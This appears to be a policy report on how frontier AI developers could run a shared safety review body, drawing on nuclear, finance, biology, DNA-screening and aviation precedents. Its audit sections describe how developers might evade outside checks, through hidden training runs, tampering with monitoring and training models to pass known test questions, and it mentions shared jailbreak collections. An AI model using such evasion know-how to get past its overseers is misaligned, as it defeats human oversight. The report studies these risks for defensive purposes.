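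These powers didn't stop two of the largest frauds in recent history. Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage firm alongside a fraudulent investment business that cost his clients billions of dollars. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* says that FINRA or its predecessor examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years. The examiners focused on matters such as the firm's finances and internal controls. Examiners also missed a $7.2 billion fraud by Allen Stanford, which InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009) called evidence of "gaping and significant problems".

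The SEC, the government regulator, also missed Madoff's fraud. The SEC's review of its examinations (2009) found that examiners never obtained trading records from an independent source to check the trades Madoff claimed to have made. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious. Examiners also closed investigations without resolving many of the questions they raised.

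A thorough reviewer can still be deceived if it sees only the evidence a company chooses to provide. An AI review body might get independent evidence by running its own tests on a model or reading the original records of a training run, instead of relying on the developer's summary. FINRA's enforcement figures are also weak evidence of how much fraud it prevents, since penalties could rise because FINRA is catching more wrongdoing or because there is more to catch.

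### Offshore oil

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. *Deep Water*, the January 2011 report of the national commission that investigated the disaster, recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modelled on INPO. It also called for a stronger and more independent government regulator.

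The commission wanted this institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards but also lobbied on its behalf, and the commission thought this conflict made it an unreliable judge of safety. Two months later, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of API.

The Center's members include oil companies, drilling contractors and suppliers. They share lessons from accidents and have outside auditors examine their safety management systems. The federal regulator requires offshore operators to have these audits, and relies on the Center to accredit the auditors. But the Center has less influence over its members than INPO has over its own. It doesn't rate each rig and show chief executives the scores at a meeting, and it can't stop a company from drilling.

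The Center publishes combined safety figures for its members. These can show whether accidents are becoming less common, but not whether the Center is the reason. No one appears to have studied its effect independently, as researchers have for Responsible Care.

The commission recognised that INPO would be hard to copy. Nuclear utilities rarely competed with each other, while oil companies competed directly and had valuable technology to protect. This may help explain why the oil industry chose a body that asked less of its members, but it doesn't explain why that body had to belong to the industry's lobbying organisation.

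### Which of these conditions do AI developers share?

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, but every US nuclear utility belongs | A condition of belonging to the trade association | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms | Voluntary |
| Inspection | Visits by INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Regular examinations by FINRA staff | Outside audits of safety management systems |
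| Sanctions | Poor ratings, pressure from other executives and possible effects on insurance | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | Fines, suspensions, expulsions and bans on individuals | No power to fine a company or stop it drilling |
| Government backing | The NRC can close a plant | No regulator enforced the code | The SEC approves rules and can overturn penalties | The regulator requires audits and relies on the Center to accredit auditors |
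| Measured results | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no non-members for comparison | No improvement in pollution, and possibly a 15.9% increase; fewer accidents; no detectable benefit from certification | Hundreds of penalties a year, but an unknown effect on fraud | No independent estimate |

AI developers have one clear advantage in being so few. Only twelve had published safety frameworks when METR compared them, while King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies. In a small group, each member can see more easily whether the others are doing their part.

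AI developers share a common reputation only partly, unlike nuclear utilities. A catastrophe caused by one AI model could bring restrictions on every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear utilities. But AI customers can tell the companies apart more easily than the public could tell one chemical producer from another. A developer therefore has some reason to be visibly safer than its rivals, and less reason to spend money helping them become safer.

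The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. Engineers from one utility could inspect another utility's plant without learning how to take its customers, but an Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's unreleased models might learn how to take OpenAI's. AI developers are closer to oil companies in this respect, and the oil industry did not create the strong, independent institute that the commission recommended.

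AI developers in the United States also lack a regulator with the NRC's clear authority to shut down a dangerous operation. The government intervened twice in the summer of 2026, so the threat of intervention is real, but it is less predictable than an established legal power. Without government oversight, SAFA would therefore start with less support than INPO or FINRA had.

No public record of AI incidents is as complete as the emissions data that chemical plants had to report. Without that data, King and Lenox could not have discovered that members of Responsible Care were improving no faster than other companies. If a shared body for AI failed in the same way, outsiders might not notice. Developers could start to fix this by reporting incidents in a common format and publishing each company's totals, even before they agree on anything more ambitious.

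## How have biologists reviewed dangerous research?

Biologists have had to decide whether some experiments are too dangerous to start. In 1974 and 2012, they paused some of their own work while they decided. Their record is the closest precedent for reviewing AI research in advance, because nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly visit plants that are already running.

### The moratorium of 1974

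In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert this "recombinant" DNA into bacteria, which then copied it. Some biologists worried about what the bacteria might do if they escaped. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. According to a timeline by the National Academies, the letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee.

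That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. More than 140 scientists from 13 countries endorsed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls it the first that scientists in any discipline had voluntarily adopted in a new field. The scientists also agreed that most research could resume with safeguards that matched the risk of each experiment, while the most dangerous experiments would stay on hold.

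On 23 June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on this principle. They set the levels of physical and biological containment required for each type of experiment. Physical containment included measures such as a sealed laboratory, while biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. If one type of containment failed, the other might still work.

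### How a proposal was reviewed

NIH had already created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. Its voting members were scientists and lay people, and federal agencies sent nonvoting representatives. The committee drafted the guidelines and advised the NIH director, who made the final decisions.

Most proposals went to the Institutional Biosafety Committee at the scientist's own university. The scientist described the planned experiment, and the local committee checked that the containment met the guidelines. A few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of modified organisms, also needed review by the national committee and approval from NIH. For example, scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The national committee supported the trial in 1983 and NIH approved it, but a federal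 judge blocked it the next year because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects.

The rules loosened as scientists gained experience. By 1980, about 80% of studies used a single laboratory strain of bacteria, *E. coli* K-12. NIH allowed many of these researchers to notify only their local committee, and in July 1981 the national committee voted to exempt work with the strain (Congressional Research Service, 1982). This kept the national committee free for unusual cases. An AI review body could delegate routine work in the same way. It would have to reconsider its exemptions more often, though, because *E. coli* K-12 changed little from year to year, while an experiment that is harmless with one AI model might be dangerous with its successor.

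### Why scientists followed the rules

Scientists followed the guidelines because NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, and few universities could afford to lose that money. Because NIH was not a regulator and the guidelines were not law, they did not bind researchers with other funding. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways to apply the guidelines to all research, but Congress never passed a law that did so.

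The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that there was still no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. Federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research, except through rules on a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins.

NIH uses its grants to influence research it doesn't pay for. In August 2026, it proposed replacing the 1976 guidelines with a policy on all research involving biohazards, including unmodified germs. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the policy would apply to every such experiment at an institution that receives any NIH money. A university with one NIH grant would therefore have to follow the policy even in a project that a drug company paid for, while a company with no NIH money would not have to follow it.

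Other funders can set conditions too. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written for a group of funders that have committed to safer research, recommends a quick check of promising proposals and a detailed review of the few that could cause widespread harm. Under the guidance, the riskiest work should go ahead only if the scientists can show that no safer research would achieve the same public health benefit. For example, a scientist who wants to know which genes help a virus spread might be able to remove genes and see which abilities it loses, instead of making it more contagious. A reviewer of AI experiments could also ask whether a safer experiment would achieve the same benefit.

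### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. The natural virus, H5N1, rarely spread between people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. NIH had helped pay for both projects, and the main argument about their risks began only when the teams tried to publish.

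In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and let governments review their policies.

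The board changed its advice on 30 March. It voted unanimously for full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12–6 for a revised version of Fouchier's. The new versions described the risks and benefits more clearly. Fouchier's, for example, explained that ferrets had not died after catching his virus through the air. Board members had also heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

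The pause lasted much longer than 60 days. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013, saying that it had achieved its aims and that several countries had settled the conditions for the work. They asked scientists in countries that had not yet done so, including the United States, to keep waiting. The US government published its funding rules the following month.

This is a real example of the coordinated pausing that others later proposed for AI. A small group agreed quickly, and although nobody could punish members for breaking the pause, it outlasted its original deadline. The researchers also knew clearly what they had stopped doing. But they had set no safety standard for resuming, and the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when the pause had achieved its aims.

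NIH also had a conflict of interest, since it was defending research it had paid for while the government was still deciding how to regulate it. Wain-Hobson describes this conflict in *The Fauci factor*, a polemical essay. He notes that three NIH leaders defended the research in a newspaper article on 30 December 2011, and argues that nobody had properly weighed its risks and benefits beforehand.

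### US policy up to 2026

Scientists call experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities "gain-of-function" research. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some of this work on flu and two other respiratory diseases. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review system. It announced a broader policy in 2024, and President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines in his order had passed without a new policy.

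The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which means work that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Research that might fall under the ban goes through several steps:

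1. The scientist states in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might be, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution analyse its risks and benefits.
3. If a government agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to prevent any banned research.
4. A national review body examines the assessment and the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
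5. If the work later appears to fall under the ban, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The first step depends on the scientist's own judgement, so a project that nobody flags may never reach the national body. To discourage scientists from hiding risky projects, the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. An AI review body would need similar audits if companies decided which projects to submit.

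The policy calls the national body "independent", but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and government officials can be members. The body can only make recommendations. The government had until 18 October 2026 to establish the body, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said suspended projects would stay paused until the new system was ready.

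SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter rules fear the wording is too vague to show which studies the government will fund. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to review their research in the same way. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that extending the ban to everyone would need a new law. Most purely computational research is also exempt, including the use of software to design new organisms, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in a laboratory.

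### Competing companies that screen DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's design. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London address. Three years later, five of the leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common method for checking orders. They compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins, and check who the customer is. Sharing a method makes it harder for a customer refused by one company to buy from another (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

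The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* claimed that the five founders had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium has since grown to 36 companies, and Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, still puts its share at about 80%. That figure is an estimate, and nobody knows how much DNA companies sell without screening. Mehta and Hopkins say that by 2024 most large manufacturers screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The consortium includes large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI, so companies from rival countries can agree on a safety procedure even when their governments distrust each other.

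Consortium membership is limited evidence that a company screens well. A company must demonstrate its screening when it joins, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) found that members did not have to pass another test afterward. A *Workshop Report* on the subject described the consortium's entry tests as "significantly out of date". Berman also notes that the consortium cannot enforce its rules.

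Researchers at MIT tested the industry by ordering fragments of the 1918 flu virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, according to the DC Journal. That means 24 of the 25 non-members also shipped them, so the members did hardly any better. With so few companies, the test can't rule out a modest benefit from membership. None of the companies knew that others were supplying the remaining pieces, a weakness that a company could not easily fix alone. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection for manufacturers that share information, which could help them notice when someone splits an order between companies.

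Many manufacturers now want the government to make screening compulsory. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for this, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A Senate bill introduced in January would require private companies to screen. A manufacturer that already pays for screening has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too, and a careful AI developer might support compulsory review for the same reason. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can also favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily.

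### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Money is the biggest difference between biology and frontier AI. NIH could influence university biologists because it paid for much of their work. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no single funder has as much power over them. The DNA manufacturers are a closer match, because they compete with each other and don't depend on research grants. But refusing a suspicious order usually costs a manufacturer one sale, while delaying a new model could cost an AI developer much of its expected income. The consortium is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would accept a costly decision from a shared review body.

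The small number of frontier developers should make an agreement easier to reach. Five manufacturers were enough to cover most of the DNA market, and 39 scientists were enough for the bird flu pause. But AI developers are rich enough to run dangerous experiments without a grant, and they can also do without a local committee's approval or a journal willing to publish the results. A university biologist usually needs all three, and someone can object at each stage.

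An escaped virus can reproduce as easily as a thief can copy a model's weights. But someone who has only read how to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a DNA manufacturer may notice the order, whereas someone who has stolen a model needs only computing power to run it. Biologists also used weakened bacteria as a second layer of containment. AI has no close equivalent, because a stolen model works as well on the thief's computers as on the developer's. AI reviewers therefore have more reason to act before release and to check security during training.

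The hazards of AI are also harder to describe in advance. Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted to postpone because biologists choose which genes to insert, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. DNA screeners are struggling with a similar problem, since a new sequence can be dangerous without resembling any known germ. A US standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026 would make companies look for dangerous functions as well as similarity to known germs. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not published its promised guidance on how to do this eleven days before that date.

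Biology's methods should transfer best to AI experiments with an obvious danger, such as OpenAI's test of its agents' cyber skills in July 2026. Reviewers could have asked beforehand how the company would keep the agents away from real systems, much as a biosafety committee asks about containment. General training runs would be harder to review because their dangers may be unknown at the start. A more useful precedent for those runs is the 2026 rule that scientists must stop and report within 24 hours if their work becomes more dangerous than expected. An AI developer could follow a similar rule only if it kept testing its models during training.

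## How can rivals review secret work?

A review board has to learn something about an unreleased model to judge it, and many of the people best qualified to judge it work for the developer's competitors. A shared review body would therefore need rules about what each reviewer may see and how reviewers may use what they learn.

### Four kinds of secret

Developers hold at least four kinds of secret, and a leak would hurt different people in each case:

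| Secret | Example | Who a leak harms | What a reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A cheaper way to train a model | The developer, which loses its lead | Enough about the training to know which dangers to look for, but rarely the whole method |
| Model weights | A copy of an unreleased model | The developer, and anyone a thief attacks with the model | The working model and sometimes its internals, but not a copy to take away |
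| Knowledge that would help an attacker | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | The public | Full details, but only for the few specialists who must reproduce the result |
| Competitively sensitive information | A price or release date | Customers, if rivals use it to stop competing | Almost nothing beyond a deadline for the review |

Stolen weights are especially dangerous because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers.

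Competitively sensitive information is unusual because developers might be happy to share it. If two companies knew each other's release dates, both could slow down, and their customers would wait longer for better products. The companies' consent therefore doesn't protect customers, and the exchange may be illegal.

A single safety case can contain all four kinds of secret: how the developer trained the model, how it protects the weights, which jailbreaks nearly succeeded, and who the first customers are. The developer would need to separate them before submitting the document, so that the specialist who checks the jailbreaks never sees the customer list.

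### Six safeguards and what they cost

An independent intermediary can collect each developer's secrets and pass on only what the others need. If Developer A reports a new jailbreak, the intermediary can try it on Developer B's model and warn B without explaining how A's model works. But the intermediary's staff may know less about frontier models than B's engineers do, so they could miss a flaw in A's evidence that those engineers might have noticed.

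Companies planning a merger have a similar problem, because they must examine each other's business while still rivals. They often give confidential files to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A review body could borrow engineers from its members on the same terms. An Anthropic engineer who examined an OpenAI model would then stay away from Anthropic's product work. The body would gain reviewers who build frontier models, but developers would be reluctant to lend their best staff. Anyone who spent a year away from product work would also fall behind in a field that changes within months.

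Reviewers can test a model on the developer's premises to protect the weights. But the developer then controls the equipment, so it might see the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that also hide the reviewers' work from the developer. Secure enclaves, which isolate a computation from the owner of the machine, could in principle protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

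Under tiered access, only a few reviewers see the most sensitive material. A biologist might read a model's answers about viruses while a security specialist inspects how the weights are stored. The danger is that no reviewer sees the whole system. If a company guarded its public service well but left its weight storage exposed, a reviewer who saw only the public service would think the company was secure. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for combining the findings, so at least one person would need broad access.

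Rival developers can receive a summary without names or technical details. They may learn from it what danger to look for, but it gives them little evidence to challenge the finding. Removing the name may not hide the source, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a reference to an unusual product could identify the company.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. The wait gives trade secrets time to lose value and makes reviewers less likely to favour a future employer, but it excludes some of the few people with recent experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor if a long wait would leave too few experts. They take a similar approach to shares, which many AI experts own. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, while other team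 members would have to disclose theirs.

A review body can choose safeguards according to the kind of secret. Testing on the developer's premises is the most effective way to protect weights, and tiered access is the most effective way to contain knowledge that would help an attacker. Clean teams and cooling-off periods matter most for trade secrets, because reviewers can't forget what they have learned. An intermediary can delete prices and most product plans, since reviewers have little need for them.

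### How much access is enough?

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". Each level requires more access than the one before and justifies more confidence in the result:

| Level | Access | What auditors can find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
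| Moderate | Several months, with partial access to the model's internals, full safety cases, samples of training records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years, with full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
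| Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident computing records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought limited assurance was already possible and that moderate assurance would be practical by the middle of the year. They recommended moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. High assurance might be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year, but only with large investments.

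A board deciding on one release would probably need moderate assurance, because auditors at that level check most or all of the safety case themselves. With limited assurance, they have to trust much of what the developer tells them. A coordinated pause is harder to check, because each developer wants to know that its rivals haven't secretly continued training. That takes high assurance and an accurate record of how each company uses its computing power. Even then, Brundage and colleagues think the result wouldn't satisfy someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity, and a rival in a close race might well expect that.

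Money is another obstacle. One moderate audit of each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would cost at least $6 million, twice the Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Brundage and colleagues also say that, for high assurance, someone other than the audited company must pay. Anthropic's promise of permanent access for outside evaluators could allow a long enough audit, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

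### What do the Forum's members tell each other?

The Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is the most developed channel between frontier companies for this kind of secret. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
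- **Threats**, such as groups that might try to steal or tamper with a model
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily, and under the first version of their agreement only members could receive it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they learn, such as designing a safety test, fixing a weakness in their own systems or preparing for an incident. All nine concern safety or security, so a company that learned about a rival's new capability should not use the information to plan a product. None clearly covers judging whether another member should release a model, so an interlab review board would probably need a new agreement.

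In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous biology and cyber requests, and planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no figures or detailed examples for either claim, so outsiders can't check them.

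The Forum has described the agreement but not published its text. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a participant complained that this made it impossible to tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. It is also unclear from the public descriptions whether the people who receive a rival's information must stay away from product work. Because sharing is voluntary, a member can keep its most alarming discovery to itself.

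The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if telling each other about a problem creates a legal duty to report it to the government. It proposes that companies formally report serious incidents but share near misses voluntarily. The warning is plausible, though it suits companies that want to avoid official attention.

### How aviation shares its mistakes

US aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA pays for the system and offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA may not ask who was involved.

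According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the program has received more than 2 million reports. When the total was 1.4 million, NASA said it had issued over 6,000 safety alerts and had never revealed the identity of anyone who reported. But confidential reports can still be inaccurate. NASA doesn't investigate most of them, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their plane dropped in turbulence. Reporting is also voluntary. The FAA therefore considers the reports useful for discovering dangers but not for measuring how common they are.

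Flight recorders provide more reliable data, but airlines at first refused to let the FAA take it off their premises because the public might then obtain it under freedom-of-information law. In 1996, Congress allowed the FAA to keep such data confidential if companies provided it voluntarily. *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the FAA rule that put this law into effect, argued that companies required to report tend to provide only what the rules demand. It also explained that anonymous reports were not enough because FAA experts couldn't ask the sender questions or work with the airline to analyse its data.

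Since 2007, a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has combined data from many airlines:

1. Each airline removes the names of the company and crew from its employees' reports and flight data.
2. MITRE, an organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA, stores the data and combines it with other sources.
3. A board that includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions decides what MITRE may study.
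4. The board sends the findings to joint safety teams, and the FAA sometimes publishes a warning.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an early version of the programme kept the data on private servers, and analysts sent their questions to those servers. This resembles testing an AI model on its developer's premises.

The public warnings can be specific. ASIAS describes a 2018 warning that planes taking off from San Francisco might overrun the runway if the crew used data for the wrong one. Pilots could act on it without knowing which airline had made the mistake. Airlines can also compare their own safety record with an anonymous industry average.

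By January 2013, the programme had access to more than 136,000 employee reports and data from over 9 million flights, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General. But the FAA's own inspectors could not use the confidential data to oversee airlines. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about the programme, 74% said access to national trends would improve their work. The FAA had planned to widen access to the trends in 2010. A follow-up audit by the same office (2021) found that inspectors still didn't have it, although the programme by then covered 99% of airline operations.

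An AI review body could copy aviation's intermediary and its public warnings. Hiding the source of a report would be harder, though, because there are far fewer frontier developers than airlines. ASIAS, aviation's program for sharing safety data, also looks for patterns across the industry and doesn't decide whether a particular airline may fly, whereas a board that rules on a release has to know whose model it is judging.

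### Courts, investors and whistleblowers

A promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. After a Comair plane crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, people suing the airline asked for safety reports that its employees had made under a voluntary programme. Comair argued that handing them over would make the programme "wither and die", but in February 2008 a federal judge ordered it to release them. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that the law restricted what the FAA could tell the public, but not what a court could demand from an airline. The judge said Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules.

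Southwest Airlines had warned that employees would report fewer problems, but Claims Journal (2008) reported that Comair would stay in the programme. Two years later, NASA (2010) was still receiving reports from 149 such programmes at 59 airlines, though these numbers can't show whether employees became less frank.

The judge expected a court order to keep the reports out of public view, according to AIN (2008). But a court ruling made important evidence public even though the airline had marked nearly all the documents it produced in the case as confidential, according to *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023).

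AI developers should expect similar demands if victims of an AI-assisted attack sue them. Keeping the records on the developer's premises wouldn't protect them, since Comair had to hand over its own files. A board could take fewer notes, but it would struggle to explain its decisions on appeal. A new law could protect the board's discussions while leaving the test results available to a court.

Listed companies also have duties to their investors. US securities law forbids misleading statements, though it doesn't require a company to announce every important event immediately. If the review body privately rejected a model, the developer could not tell investors that the launch was on schedule. Reviewers would have inside information, because news of a rejection or delay could move the developer's share price. The body would have to ban reviewers from trading, and its confidentiality agreements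 would have to let developers tell investors whatever the law requires.

Those agreements should also make an exception for whistleblowers. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, engineers who worked beside the operators exposed a problem that INPO's inspectors had missed. The FAA's 2001 rule could keep an employee's name secret, but a separate law protected airline and contractor staff from retaliation. AI reviewers would need both protections. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but it may not cover a reviewer who works for a shared body. For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for people who reveal hidden computing power.

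### What could a board publish?

If a board never publishes its verdicts, outsiders can't tell whether it is doing its job. Critics of the FAA's 2001 rule similarly argued that secrecy would help airlines hide problems. One called it paternalistic to withhold information because the public might misinterpret it. The FAA agreed that the public had a strong interest in disclosure and that fear of misinterpretation didn't by itself justify secrecy. But it said it would never receive some of the data unless it protected them from disclosure. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential to encourage candour.

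A board can ease the conflict between candor and public disclosure by publishing its verdict but keeping interviews, early reports and raw data confidential. People are more likely to speak openly if this evidence stays private, and the public mainly needs the conclusion. U.S. aviation law makes a similar distinction by barring the FAA from giving the public voluntary safety reports or studies from its Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program, unless they contain nothing likely to identify who supplied the information. But this is weak evidence that companies would stay candid if a board published verdicts on named models, because a developer that feared a public rejection might show the board less.

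The timing of publication could reduce this problem. A board could keep a rejection confidential while the developer fixed the model, and publish it only if the developer released the model anyway. This would reward developers for raising problems early and make those that ignored a verdict explain themselves to customers. It would also keep unreleased products secret from competitors. If a company used a model only internally, the board could publish the rejection after a fixed period.

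Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary of what the auditors examined, their level of assurance and their conclusions, and the auditors would confirm that the summary was fair. In the invented case described earlier, if Developer A had ignored its rejection, the board could have published this:

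> On 17 April, the board rejected Developer A's safety case. Two outside organisations made 400 attempts to misuse the model, and three succeeded. This result does not support Developer A's claim that fewer than 0.5% of attempts would succeed. The evaluators tested the model with and without its refusal training but did not examine its training data. The level of assurance is limited.

Customers could see from this how strong the evidence was. The notice doesn't reveal how the three successful attempts worked, how Developer A built the model or protects its weights, or which companies planned to buy it.

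Some evidence may be too dangerous to show even to confidential reviewers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish their evidence if that was safe. Otherwise, they would show it to confidential reviewers and publish a summary explaining any omissions. If even confidential review was too dangerous, they could mention their claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. A review board could follow the same rule and refuse to approve any model whose developer would not let an outsider check the evidence.

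## When does joint review break competition law?

A review body could protect every secret and still break competition law, because the law also limits what rivals may agree to do. Competitors are supposed to decide separately what to sell, when and at what price, and a shared review body takes some of those decisions away from each company. US and EU law both allow some joint safety work, but how much they allow depends more on the terms of the agreement than on the companies' motives.

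### What counts as an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law on cooperation between competitors. It bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues under Section 1 must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it was unreasonable.

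A developer that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. That remains true if its rivals notice the delay and each decides to wait too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had offered no facts that suggested an agreement.

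But rivals can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or even speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to make competing cinemas charge higher prices. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the plan, but they largely went along with it. The Supreme Court found an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan involved the others and took part anyway.

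Developers can't avoid Section 1 by setting up a separate organisation either. The teams of the National Football League licensed their logos through a company they owned together, and argued that its decisions were those of a single business. The Court rejected that argument in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) because the teams were still separate businesses with their own interests. A court would probably reach the same conclusion about a review body run by AI developers. Even if independent experts wrote its verdicts, the developers' promise to obey them would still be an agreement between competitors.

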